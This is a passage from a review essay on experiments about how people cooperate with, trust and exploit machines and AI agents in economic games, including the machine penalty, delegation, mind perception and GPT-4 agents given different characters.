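Players were less generous and less cooperative throughout when ChatGPT decided for the other side, partly because they were unsure what it would do. In the fifth game, each side named one of five planets, and both earned more if they named the same one. Nobody can exploit a partner in this game, yet only 60 per cent of players named the most popular planet when ChatGPT chose for the other side, compared with 69 per cent when a person did. Players seem to have been less sure which planet ChatGPT would name, and similar doubts would make them less willing to trust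 or cooperate with it.

Uncertainty cannot explain why they returned less money in the trust game. But they returned only about 8 per cent less, whereas in Karpus and colleagues' game the share of second players who chose the equal split fell by more than half when the partner was an AI. The two games are not quite comparable, because Dvorak and colleagues let players return any part of the money and Karpus and colleagues offered only two options. Still, the contrast suggests that people exploit a machine much less when they know that a person will lose money as a result. The true difference in the trust game could be even smaller, because answering for a person and for ChatGPT side by side may have encouraged players to think they should treat the two differently.

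People might treat a person represented by a machine worse out of resentment. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that people can use machines to avoid blame for an unfavourable offer, and a partner who suspects this might want to punish them. Dvorak and colleagues' results count against this explanation. In some versions the person had chosen to let ChatGPT decide, and in others ChatGPT took over at random, so the person was not responsible. Players were about equally prosocial in both cases. On average, they also rated delegating as somewhat appropriate.

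Partners also treated ChatGPT no better when it was made more like the person it represented, although they thought this brought its decisions somewhat closer to what that person wanted. Some participants first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT received their answers as instructions.

In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided behaved much as they did towards a person, although they expected many others to delegate. Von Schenk and colleagues' uninformed participants behaved selfishly, but they could tell themselves that nobody would receive the machine's money. Dvorak and colleagues' players did not have that excuse, because a person would receive the money in either case.

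An older experiment, reported in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016), found a similar penalty when 194 people divided 20 lottery tickets with a partner. They offered 7.1 tickets on average when they believed another participant would respond, and 6.3 when they believed a computer agent would respond on another participant's behalf. The researchers suggest that an agent increases the social distance between the two people, much as anonymity does. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), de Melo and Terada write that people see humans as "us" and machines as "them", even when the machine acts for somebody else, and so cooperate less with the machine.

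### Three-player bargaining

Godazgar and colleagues found a more persistent penalty. They put players in groups of three, who had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each point's value started at 25.5 pence and fell steadily to zero, which gave everyone a reason to settle quickly. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one round determined each player's bonus.

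All 2,234 players in the analysis were people, but each player saw the others labelled as human or AI. Players did not know their own label, so they could not bargain more timidly from knowing that others saw them as machines. About 9 per cent later said they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI, which is low for an experiment of this kind.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 73 pence a round and those labelled human earned 88, a difference of about 18 per cent. Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 84 per cent of rounds, compared with 88 per cent for those labelled human. The researchers attribute 71 per cent of the earnings gap to worse terms within deals and 29 per cent to being left out of them. Even when all three players agreed, those labelled AI received less. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds, even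 though the players labelled AI were people and bargained like people.

Godazgar and colleagues told half the groups that they might include AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. They expected players to penalise an AI agent less if it was acting for a person, because that person would have something to lose. But players labelled human earned 16.0 pence a round more than players labelled AI in the groups told about AI agents, and 14.8 pence more in the groups told about delegation.

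A human beneficiary may still make a difference to bargaining. The researchers estimate that describing the AI as a delegate reduced the gap by 0.7 pence, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 8.4 pence to an increase of 6.9 pence. Delegation could have halved the gap without the experiment reliably detecting it. It is very unlikely to have removed the gap, or to have reduced it by about two thirds, as a human beneficiary did in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment.

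### Why do the results differ?

In all these experiments, people treated a person worse when a machine stood between them. The results differ on how much better people treated a machine when a person benefited than when nobody did. The table shows the results that can be compared. A dash means that the experiment had no such partner.

| | A person | A machine acting or earning for a person | A machine with nobody behind it |
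|---|---|---|---|
| **Von Schenk and colleagues:** choices in which people shared | 30% | 24% | 9–13% |
| **De Melo and colleagues:** tickets offered out of 20 | 7.1 | 6.3 | – |
| **Dvorak and colleagues:** ultimatum offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | – |
| **Godazgar and colleagues:** earnings per round | 88p | 73p | 72p |

One likely explanation is that Godazgar and colleagues' players had less reason to think about who would receive the machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants exactly who that was. Godazgar and colleagues told players that others might have delegated their decisions, but the paper does not report that players were also told who would receive the earnings. Players had to work this out, and while they bargained against the clock, the screen showed them only the word "AI". Those who did not think it through would have seen no difference between a delegate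 and an independent agent.

But people can respond to a beneficiary they have to infer. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, the payment rule only implied that the model's earnings might go to another participant, yet responders accepted more of its unfair offers and agreements came earlier than when its earnings went to nobody. So a vague description is probably not the whole explanation.

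The experiments also differ in how much a player must give up to help someone else. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, a participant could sometimes give up a small amount to raise the partner's payoff by more. Godazgar and colleagues' players divided a fixed number of points, so giving one person a point meant someone else got one fewer. If a player who is ahead puts weight *w* on a partner's payoff and 1 − *w* on their own, they will give away £1 only if *w* is greater than 0.5. The average weights are all lower than this: 0.35 for a person, about 0.25 for a machine with a human beneficiary and roughly zero for other machines. A beneficiary could therefore raise the weight considerably without changing how an average player divides a fixed sum. Some people must have a weight above 0.5, or nobody would give anything in an ordinary dictator game, but a beneficiary should still make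 less difference when players must give up more to help.

However, the weights do not explain Fu and colleagues' results. A responder who receives less than half is behind, and the weight when behind hardly depended on who received the machine's money. The responders in Fu and colleagues' study were reluctant to take money from somebody who had not made the offer, which is different from wanting to give that person more.

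Godazgar and colleagues' game also included a third player, who could take the points that an AI lost, and the opening offers suggest that this mattered. When players labelled human faced two human opponents, they offered each 3.0 points and kept 6.0. When one opponent was labelled AI, they offered it 2.4, offered the human 3.3 and kept 6.3. The AI was thus offered 0.6 points less than a human in an all-human group, and about half of the difference went to the other opponent and half to the proposer. When both opponents were labelled AI, the proposer offered each 2.5 and kept 7.0.

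Some of the penalty in mixed groups therefore came from favouring one opponent over the other. In a two-player game, a participant who remembers the person behind a machine weighs that person's interest only against his own. In a group of three, he may also have to choose between a person who is present and one whom an AI represents, and may well prefer the former. Godazgar and colleagues found no clear evidence that players exploited an AI once they had chosen it as their only partner. In these two-player deals, people kept 5.4 points on average with an AI partner and 5.3 with a human one.

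Players may also have offered an AI less because they expected it to accept less. Telling them that a person benefits would not change that expectation, because the beneficiary does not decide whether to accept. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a human beneficiary did not significantly raise the offers people made to the model, although it made them accept more of the model's offers. Fu and colleagues think the first player's strong bargaining position mattered more. A proposer with the advantage tends to use it against anyone, while a responder who is about to reject an offer has to think about who will lose the money.

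Expectations cannot explain all of the low offers. De Melo and colleagues also had their participants play the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his share whether or not the responder accepts, so he doesn't need to guess what the responder will accept. People offered fewer tickets in this game, 5.2 on average compared with 8.3 in the ultimatum game, but the difference between offers to a person and to a person's agent was about the same in both. With only 194 participants the estimate is rough, but it suggests that people are less generous to someone represented by an agent even when they have no strategic reason to be.

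### Acting through a machine

Treating a machine unfairly is different from using one to deal with other people. A driver might program his own car to let others in but refuse to let in an empty self-driving car when he is at the wheel, without contradicting himself. In the lottery-ticket experiment, participants who programmed an agent to make their offer gave 7.1 tickets on average, while those who made the offer themselves gave 6.3. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes a later experiment in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma with autonomous vehicles. They programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves, according to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*. The researchers had expected the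 opposite, and think that people who decide in advance are less tempted by a quick gain. However, Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that delegating can make people more dishonest.

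## What does cooperation with a machine reveal about the mind people see in it?

People may cooperate with a machine without seeing a mind in it. A driver might let an empty driverless car into the queue out of habit, because he expects it to push in anyway, or for the sake of the passenger it is going to collect. Yet researchers have often assumed a link between how people treat a machine and whether they see a mind in it. In 2013, Torta and colleagues proposed using the ultimatum game to measure how far people humanise robots, and neuroscientists have used computer opponents as a "non-social" comparison, assuming that people see no mind in them. To test that link, researchers have to ask people about the machine's mind separately, or change what people think about its mind and see whether their conduct changes too.

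### Agency and experience

Most of this research builds on a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. They had people compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God, on eighteen mental capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. The answers varied along two main dimensions, experience and agency. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports that people attributed plenty of both to adult humans, but only moderate agency and very little experience to machines.

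The survey also included moral questions. When asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, people tended to choose the one with more agency, as Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) report in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*. Experience mattered more when people were asked which character it would be more painful to harm. Something therefore seems to be a suitable target for blame if it has agency and a possible victim if it has experience.

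People in economic games should therefore be more likely to punish a greedy machine than to feel guilty about keeping money from it. This roughly matches earlier experiments, in which people often rejected unfair offers from machines and humans at similar rates but felt less guilty about exploiting machines. But the 2007 survey only measured mind perception, and its characters differed in many other ways. For example, people's reluctance to punish a baby may have little to do with its ability to plan.

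Zhang and colleagues directly manipulated how much of a mind people saw in a machine. They analysed answers from 625 people in the UK who read about "Alice", described as either a human or one of four machines. The machine descriptions differed by a few words that made Alice seem more or less able to plan and act, and more or less able to feel. Participants then rated how harmful, intentional and wrong Alice's conduct was in nine scenarios, such as a traffic guard's mistake that leads to a collision.

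The researchers expressed wrongness *W* as a function of perceived harm *H* and intention *I*, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

*W* = *c* + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*I* + *b*₃*HI*

The last term lets intention matter more when the harm is greater. Putting extreme values into their fitted equations gives these predictions:

| | Harmful accident (*H* = 1, *I* = 0) | Same harm, fully intended (*H* = 1, *I* = 1) |
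|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| **Machine with high agency** | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| **Machine with low agency** | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged a machine they thought had little agency mostly by the damage it did. When they thought it had more agency, they were more forgiving of accidents and harsher about intended harm, much as they were with a person. Describing the machine as able to feel made no consistent difference. These results are good evidence that perceived agency affects blame, but weak evidence that a perceived ability to feel is unimportant, because the machine acted on others in every scenario. Its perceived ability to feel should matter mainly when somebody does something to it, as when a player in a trust game keeps all the money.

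### Brain imaging

Neuroscientists have tried to detect mind perception without asking people about it. They look for activity in brain regions that people use when thinking about what someone else believes or wants, especially the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes several such experiments. In one, by McCabe and colleagues (2001), people who cooperated in a trust game had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when they faced a person than when they faced a computer. Gallagher and colleagues (2002) found a similar difference in rock–paper–scissors, and Rilling and colleagues (2004) found one in the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In Rilling's experiment, the "human" and "computer" partners played identically, so the difference came from what participants believed about their partner.

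These experiments varied how the partner was labeled, and the researchers inferred mind perception from brain scans. Participants learned that the computer chose randomly in the study by Rilling and colleagues, and that it followed simple fixed rules in the one by Gallagher and colleagues. Such a partner gives people little to think about, so the results don't show how people would respond to a machine they believed could reason. The medial prefrontal cortex is also active when people think about themselves, so activity there is only indirect evidence that they are thinking about another mind.

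*Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008) used more varied partners. Before entering the scanner, twenty men met four opponents across a table: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a child-sized robot with a face, and a man. They then played a repeated game against each, not knowing that the opponents' responses were all random. Activity in both regions rose steadily from the laptop to the Lego arms to the robot to the man. Participants also reported more fun and competition with the more human-like opponents.

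Yet participants made similar choices with all four partners. People may therefore treat two partners alike while thinking about their minds very differently. However, the game was not a good test of fairness. Krach and colleagues called it a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting never earned a player more points. A player who cooperated got 20 points if the opponent cooperated and 10 if the opponent defected, while a player who defected got 20 or nothing. The only advantage of defecting was that it could put the player ahead of the opponent. The researchers also told participants both to win and to reach a high score, which made them press the two buttons about equally often and left little room for their choices to differ between partners.

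In other imaging studies, people did treat computers worse. *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework* reports an average cooperation rate of 46 per cent with supposed humans and 34 per cent with computers. Sakaiya, Shiraito and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions*, varied both the partner label and the partner's strategy. They found that cooperating in return with humans while exploiting computers was associated with activity in the left amygdala, a region involved in emotion. People may therefore treat a machine differently because they feel differently about it, regardless of what they think is going on inside it.

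### Does a perceived mind predict generosity?

A more direct approach is to have people play a game and also rate their partner's mind. De Kleijn, van Es and colleagues (2019) did this at Leiden University in *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior*. Each participant sat opposite one of four partners: a laptop, a six-legged robot, a robot with a head and large eyes, or a woman working for the experimenters. Participants first divided €10 in a dictator game, then made offers in eight rounds of the ultimatum game, with between €1 and €50 at stake. They received 18.75 per cent of what they earned. Only 16 of the 136 participants were men, so the researchers analysed only the women's results.

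In the ultimatum game, offers did not differ significantly between partners. But participants who attributed more human capacities to their partner offered slightly more. This tendency was about equally strong with every partner and explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in offers. Participants' answers about whether the partner was ambitious, had a goal and understood language best predicted their offers. In the dictator game, these attributions did not predict generosity.

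De Kleijn and colleagues interpret the ultimatum offers as reflecting both strategy and a concern for fairness. The dictator game favours the strategic explanation. Someone who thinks a robot has goals may expect it to refuse a low offer, which is a reason to offer more in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, where the robot has no veto. The cause is also hard to identify because participants answered the questions only after the ultimatum game, in which their partner had turned down every offer below 30 per cent. Those refusals may well have made the robot seem to have goals.

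The dictator game results do not fit well with the idea that a human appearance makes people generous. Participants gave the woman 45 per cent on average but the robot with eyes only 34 per cent, the least of any partner. De Kleijn and colleagues suggest that participants found this robot uncanny because it looked as though it should move but sat still. However, participants did not attribute significantly more human qualities to it than to the laptop or the six-legged robot. The experiment therefore varied the machines' appearance without changing how much of a mind people saw in them.

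Lee, Lucas and Gratch (2021) manipulated the minds people perceived in artificial agents by describing the agents as having more or less capacity to think (agency) and to feel. In the dictator game, people gave more to agents described as having emotions. In the ultimatum game, both capacities led to higher offers. This fits the distinction between thinking and feeling, because only the ultimatum game gives players a reason to care how their partner will reason. In a longer negotiation, however, agents described as having little agency earned more points than those described as having a lot, even though all of them used the same tactics, so perceiving a capable mind can make people bargain harder.

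People may also link mind and blame differently when they are unsure who is at fault. Kawai and colleagues told 48 people in Japan to expect about 500 yen from a game, which was more than anyone would earn. Participants played with a woman, a small talking robot and a computer, all choosing at random, and blamed the three about equally for the shortfall. Those who thought the robot had more agency were less inclined to see it as the cause, perhaps because they doubted that an intelligent robot would make a mistake like that. Those who thought it had more experience held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared with the computer.

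This study measured mind perception without manipulating it, and its results are nearly the reverse of those in the 2007 survey, where it was clear who had caused the death. A similar complication appears in an earlier ultimatum game experiment by van Dijk, which de Kleijn and colleagues describe. Participants were less likely to reject offers from proposers they humanised more, although greater agency should have made those proposers easier to blame. So knowing exactly how much agency someone saw in a machine would not always let researchers predict whether that person would punish it.

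### Predicting a machine without believing that it feels

Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, had 41 men play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents: a supposed human, a computer and a roulette wheel. The same program controlled all three. Participants rated each opponent's agency and experience from 1 to 7.

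| | Cooperated, out of 30 rounds | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 12.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| **Computer** | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| **Roulette wheel** | 9.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Participants cooperated with the computer about as often as with a human, yet rated it no more capable of feeling than a roulette wheel. Cogoni and colleagues believe that participants humanised the computer while playing, then corrected themselves when answering the questions. This is possible, and it resembles the Stanford group's view that people misreport their social responses. But if researchers dismiss participants' answers whenever they conflict with their behaviour, they can no longer use the ratings to test whether people who cooperate with a machine see a mind in it.

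The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a better explanation. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work out its physics, which is hopeless in practice for a computer. The second is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program will do best by assuming that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger.

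Dennett holds that if this strategy works reliably, there is no further fact about whether the program "really" has beliefs and goals. Many philosophers think this makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. But both sides can accept that a chess player may say the program wants his queen without thinking that losing would hurt it. In the terms of the 2007 survey, the intentional stance involves attributing agency but not experience.

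Even an entirely selfish player might take this stance because of the payoffs in Cogoni and colleagues' game. Mutual cooperation paid €2 each, mutual defection paid €1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got €3 and left the other with nothing. The participant moved first, and his opponent saw his choice before responding. The program answered cooperation with cooperation 67 per cent of the time, and defection with defection 90 per cent of the time. Cooperating therefore earned about 0.67 × 2 = €1.34, while defecting earned 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = €1.20. Against a wheel that landed on each choice half the time whatever the player did, cooperating would earn €1 and defecting €2. A player who thought the computer responded to his moves and the wheel did not would have good reason to cooperate more with the computer, even if he cared nothing for either.

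The study is also too small to prove that people treated the human and the computer equally. The reported uncertainty is consistent with participants cooperating anywhere from about 10 per cent less to about 20 per cent more with the computer than with the human. Participants also always played with the human first, while they were still learning the game.

People sometimes cooperate with a computer because they see less of a mind in it. *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* reports that people in a repeated game were less likely to retaliate after a computer defected than after a human did, and more likely to cooperate unconditionally. The researchers suggest that people may not regard a computer's defection as a breach of trust because they see no intention behind it. Another possibility is that people think a computer cannot learn from punishment. In either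 case, someone judging only by how often people cooperated would wrongly conclude that they saw more of a mind in the computer than in the human.

A machine's behaviour can also matter more than its label. Hayashi and Okada (2017), in *Compound effects of expectations and actual behaviors in human-agent interaction*, analysed how 73 students responded to repeated ultimatum offers from a program, which they presented sometimes as a human and sometimes as a computer. When the offers were random, students rejected more of them if the program was presented as a human. When the program adjusted its offers according to a rule, for example by repeating any split that the student had accepted, the label made no significant difference. Students seem to have responded to the pattern when they could see one, and to have relied on the label mainly when they could not. The study did not measure mind perception,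 but its results are what one would expect if people take the intentional stance towards anything that behaves predictably.

### Do people cooperate with computers by mistake?

All these interpretations assume that participants understood the game. Experiments with the public goods game pose the most serious challenge to that assumption. In the standard version, each of four players has 20 units of money, and every unit a player contributes returns 0.4 units to each member of the group. Contributing a unit therefore costs a player 0.6 units, no matter what the others do.

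Researchers often ask players to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. About 60 per cent of players are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when others do. Economists have taken this as evidence that most people will give up money to be fair.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 people fill in the table for a group whose other players were computers. Nobody else could benefit from their contributions, so concern for other people's earnings could not explain them. Participants nevertheless divided into the same types as in games with people, and about half were conditional cooperators. The researchers also found that participants who contributed more with computers tended to contribute more with people, and that differences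 in understanding could explain the pattern in both games.

They also asked participants whether the contribution that would earn a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because contributing nothing always earns the most. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that people who got this wrong cooperated more, and that conditional cooperators got it wrong more often than those who never contributed. The standard test questions had not prevented the misunderstanding. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew explains that many participants seemed to think being generous would make them money.

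The link between misunderstanding and cooperation is the most important of these results because it does not depend on assuming that nobody would knowingly give money to a computer. If participants gave because they were being kind to the computers or saw minds in them, there is no obvious reason why those who misunderstood the payoffs would have given more.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people in Lausanne filled in the table once for human partners and once for computers. The laboratory forbids deception, and participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer.

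| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators** | 76% | 69% |
| **People who never contributed** | 10% | 17% |
| **Average share of money contributed** | 34% | 30% |

Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as someone who cared about fairness only to people would, while 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. The presentation of the table also affected people's answers. When 64 participants saw a table already filled in with the maximum contribution in every box, only one changed all the entries for computers to zero. But mistakes cost participants little, since the average contribution to computers was 6 units, which cost a participant 3.6 units, or between 14 and 18 Swiss centimes.

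Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training before they played. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of contributor types also differed. The researchers conclude that contributions in games with people mostly reflect real concern for others, and that social norms may be the main reason people still contribute when playing with computers.

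In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply that the training did not work as well as it seemed. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a selfish player should contribute if the others contributed 30 units in total, and almost everyone correctly answered zero. But in one of the two experiments, 74 per cent of participants still gave the wrong answer to the question that Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used. These participants may have thought, for instance, that their contribution could influence what others gave in the same round. Strømland and colleagues add that Wang and colleagues found a pattern of increasing contributions even with computers, which is also consistent with confusion.

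Another experiment, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. This information did not significantly change their contributions, and the researchers conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain cooperation. If participants absorbed the information, the result is strong evidence that confusion is not the main reason people contribute in ordinary games. The result does not show why people contribute when the other players are computers.

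Confusion thus plausibly explains much of the cooperation with computers in public goods games, though probably not all of it. It is a less plausible explanation in simpler games, where a player can easily see what each choice will cost. Confusion also makes people treat humans and machines more alike, because someone who misunderstands the payoffs will make the same mistake with both. It therefore can't explain why Karpus and colleagues' participants repaid an AI's trust less than half as often as a person's, but it could explain some experiments in which people appeared to treat the two equally.

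### Habit, self-image and hidden people

People who understand a game perfectly may also cooperate with a machine out of habit, as the Stanford group proposed, without seeing a mind in it. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' computers had no faces or voices, so habit would explain cooperation with them only if written instructions are enough to trigger it. The 2022 study adds that if habits misfire with computers, they may also misfire with anonymous strangers. Generosity to a person in a laboratory would then be weak evidence of concern for that person, and an unreliable baseline for judging how people treat machines.

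Self-image is another possible motive. Someone may return a shopping trolley in an empty car park at night because he likes to think of himself as a person who does, and may match a computer's contribution for the same reason. The 2022 study dismisses this explanation because it holds that self-image cannot be a rational motive for giving to a computer. This seems too quick, since people can value keeping to a rule even when breaking it would hurt nobody. But self-image does not explain why people who misunderstand the payoffs cooperate more. It fits the trust game better, where about a third of second players split the money with an AI although they could see what this would cost them.

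Participants may also be thinking of a hidden person, either someone they suspect of secretly controlling the computer or whoever will receive its money. The 2022 study notes that participants who distrust the instructions may equally suspect that their "human" partners are computers. There is better evidence that participants care who receives the money. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, people shared more with a machine when a person received its earnings than when nobody did. The machine's own mind did not differ between these conditions, so it cannot explain the extra generosity.

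### Inferring minds from conduct

Cooperation is evidence that someone sees a mind in a machine only to the extent that people who see one cooperate more than people who do not. Suppose one person in ten thinks a computer has feelings, and nine in ten of them cooperate with it. If 69 per cent of everyone else also cooperates, only about 13 per cent of cooperators think it has feelings, compared with 10 per cent of the whole population. If only 20 per cent of the others cooperate, the share rises to about 33 per cent. Habit, confusion and concern for a person behind the machine all raise the number of people who cooperate without thinking the machine has feelings, which makes cooperation weaker evidence.

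Choices that depend on how a machine will respond can show that people attribute agency to it, at least in Dennett's sense. A player who cooperates with a computer but not with a roulette wheel probably thinks that the computer takes account of his moves. Inferring that someone thinks a machine can feel would require a gift that the machine can neither demand nor repay, from a person who understands what they are giving up and knows that nobody else will benefit. Such gifts are rare, and even then the giver might simply be following a rule. The dictator game results of Lee, Lucas and Gratch are the best evidence that believing in a machine's feelings makes people more generous, but they don't let us infer the belief from the generosity, since people may be generous without it.

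Inferring from unfair treatment that someone sees no mind is just as risky. A quarter of Karpus and colleagues' second players kept all the money when a person had trusted them, presumably without doubting that the person had a mind. Most of those who exploited the AI had expected it to cooperate, and people can form that expectation by treating the AI as an agent with goals. Similarly, a driver who pulls ahead of an empty self-driving car may be counting on it to notice him, judge the distance and brake.

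## What makes people cooperate with machines as much as with people?

A driver who expects an empty self-driving car to brake can save a few seconds by pulling in front of it. He might let it go first if he thought somebody was inside, if such cars sometimes refused to give way, or if he knew other drivers would think badly of him. Researchers have tested laboratory versions of these changes, and several reduced or eliminated the machine penalty. The reasons matter because someone can cooperate with a machine as often as with a person without thinking he owes it anything.

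### Hiding what the partner is

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted a program that could build cooperation with a stranger in many kinds of repeated game. They compared 25 existing algorithms, and the best all-round performer was S++. It switches between ready-made strategies, some of which try to bully the partner while others offer a fair deal. To choose between them, it keeps a target payoff per round, *α*, and considers only strategies that might reach it. If it earns an average of *R* over the next *m* rounds, its new target is

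*λ*ᵐ*α* + (1 − *λ*ᵐ)*R*

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points a round, the target starts at 3 and *λ*ᵐ is 0.9. If the partner keeps defecting and the program earns only 1 point a round, the target falls to 2.8. The program gradually settles for less with a partner who will not cooperate.

S++ and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, though people also struggled to cooperate with one another. Crandall and colleagues then let players choose messages from a fixed list before each round, such as proposals, threats and praise. A new version of the program, S#, sent messages that matched its current strategy and took account of its partner's proposals. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games on a screen that hid who their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two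 people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, although it made more threats and gave less praise than people did.

Nobody had told these participants that S# was a machine, so they could hardly hold that against it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested what happens when people are told. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages, against either S++ or a person. About half the participants were told correctly whether their partner was a machine or a person, and the rest were told the opposite.

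Participants cooperated slightly more with the program S++ (46 per cent) than with people (41 per cent), mostly because cooperation between people declined over time while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosing that S++ was a bot reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. The program's target also fell further when participants knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

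Since the same partners played under both labels, poor play by the machine cannot explain the penalty. Self-interest does not explain it well either, because participants who cooperated more with the program also tended to earn more. The researchers told another 190 people that they would play a bot and that people seemed to do better by treating it like a human. This advice made essentially no difference.

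In the study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the label had no significant effect in the first round, when participants had nothing else to go on, but it did in the second and third rounds, whether the partner had cooperated or defected. The researchers call the penalty a prejudice that people bring to the game, but such a prejudice would be expected to show in the first round. The study may have missed a small effect there, or people may give a machine less credit than a person for the same good behaviour. In either case, concealment removes the penalty only because people no longer see the label, and it deceives them.

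### Agents that are fair but not always kind

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a similar level of cooperation without hiding which partners were machines. They had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Some played with other students and others with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each round, both players sent two messages in their own words, then chose at the same time whether to cooperate. The results below come from the half of participants who knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

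Each agent's prompt gave it one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint result, while selfish agents tried to get the most points for themselves. Fair agents weighed their own interest against the joint interest, giving slightly more weight to their own. None of the prompts included instructions on whether to cooperate or keep promises.

| Agent | How it played | People's cooperation, compared with human partners |
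|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Almost always cooperated and kept its promises | 0.52 standard deviations lower |
| **Fair** | Usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise | 0.11 lower, not significant |
| **Selfish** | Usually defected and often broke its promises | 0.97 lower |

With 144 people in each group, the data are still compatible with a drop of about a third of a standard deviation when the agents were fair. The experiment shows that any remaining penalty was modest, but it doesn't rule one out.

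People cooperated less with selfish agents, as they probably would with selfish people. The result for cooperative agents looks like algorithm exploitation, but no participant faced a person who always cooperated, so the experiment cannot show that people exploited these agents because they were machines. Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment with participants who knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. The main results were the same, which suggests that the agents' behavior mattered more than whether they were labeled as machines.

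### Did broken promises help?

Fair agents broke some of their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that occasional promise-breaking went with more cooperation from people. They fitted a curve to participants' cooperation rates in which *b* is the share of promises that the agents broke. The curve rises and falls with

2.87*b* − 9.65*b*² + 5.96*b*³

which is highest when *b* is about 0.18 and lowest when it is about 0.9. Cooperation was therefore greatest where agents broke nearly a fifth of their promises. One possible reason is that people cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate but will not let others take advantage of them. Wang and colleagues think that fair agents come closest to this human pattern.

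The researchers did not vary promise-breaking on its own, so the curve does not show that breaking promises makes people cooperate. Cooperative agents kept their promises, fair agents broke a few and selfish agents broke many. The rise at the start of the curve may therefore only reflect that people cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, whatever the reason. The agents also wrote different messages, and people reached agreements to cooperate most often with fair agents.

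People's behaviour may also have influenced how the agents behaved. Before choosing, each agent considered the messages and the results of past games. Human coders who read the fair agents' reasoning found that these agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. So an agent might defect because its partner sounded likely to cheat. To find out whether broken promises help, an experimenter would have to assign otherwise identical agents to break them at different rates.

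If people do cooperate with machines, they may do so out of self-interest rather than a respect for fairness. Wang and colleagues argue that participants had no selfish reason to cooperate, because they never met the same partner twice. But a participant who thinks of all "intelligent machines" as copies of one program may expect the next copy to retaliate for how they treated the last.

### Descriptive norms

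After the ten rounds, participants estimated how often others in the same condition had cooperated, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. These estimates measured the perceived descriptive norm. They were highest among participants who had played with fair agents, and significantly higher than among those who had played with people. Participants who had played with cooperative agents were divided, with some expecting others to cooperate in return and some expecting others to exploit the agents. The estimates were more strongly related to how much a participant had cooperated than anything else the researchers measured.

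Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents establish cooperation as a norm. However, participants who played with agents had to guess what other participants did, and people who have just cooperated may well assume that others did the same. Their behaviour could have shaped their estimates as easily as their estimates could have shaped their behaviour. The question also measures only Bicchieri's empirical expectation, not the normative one.

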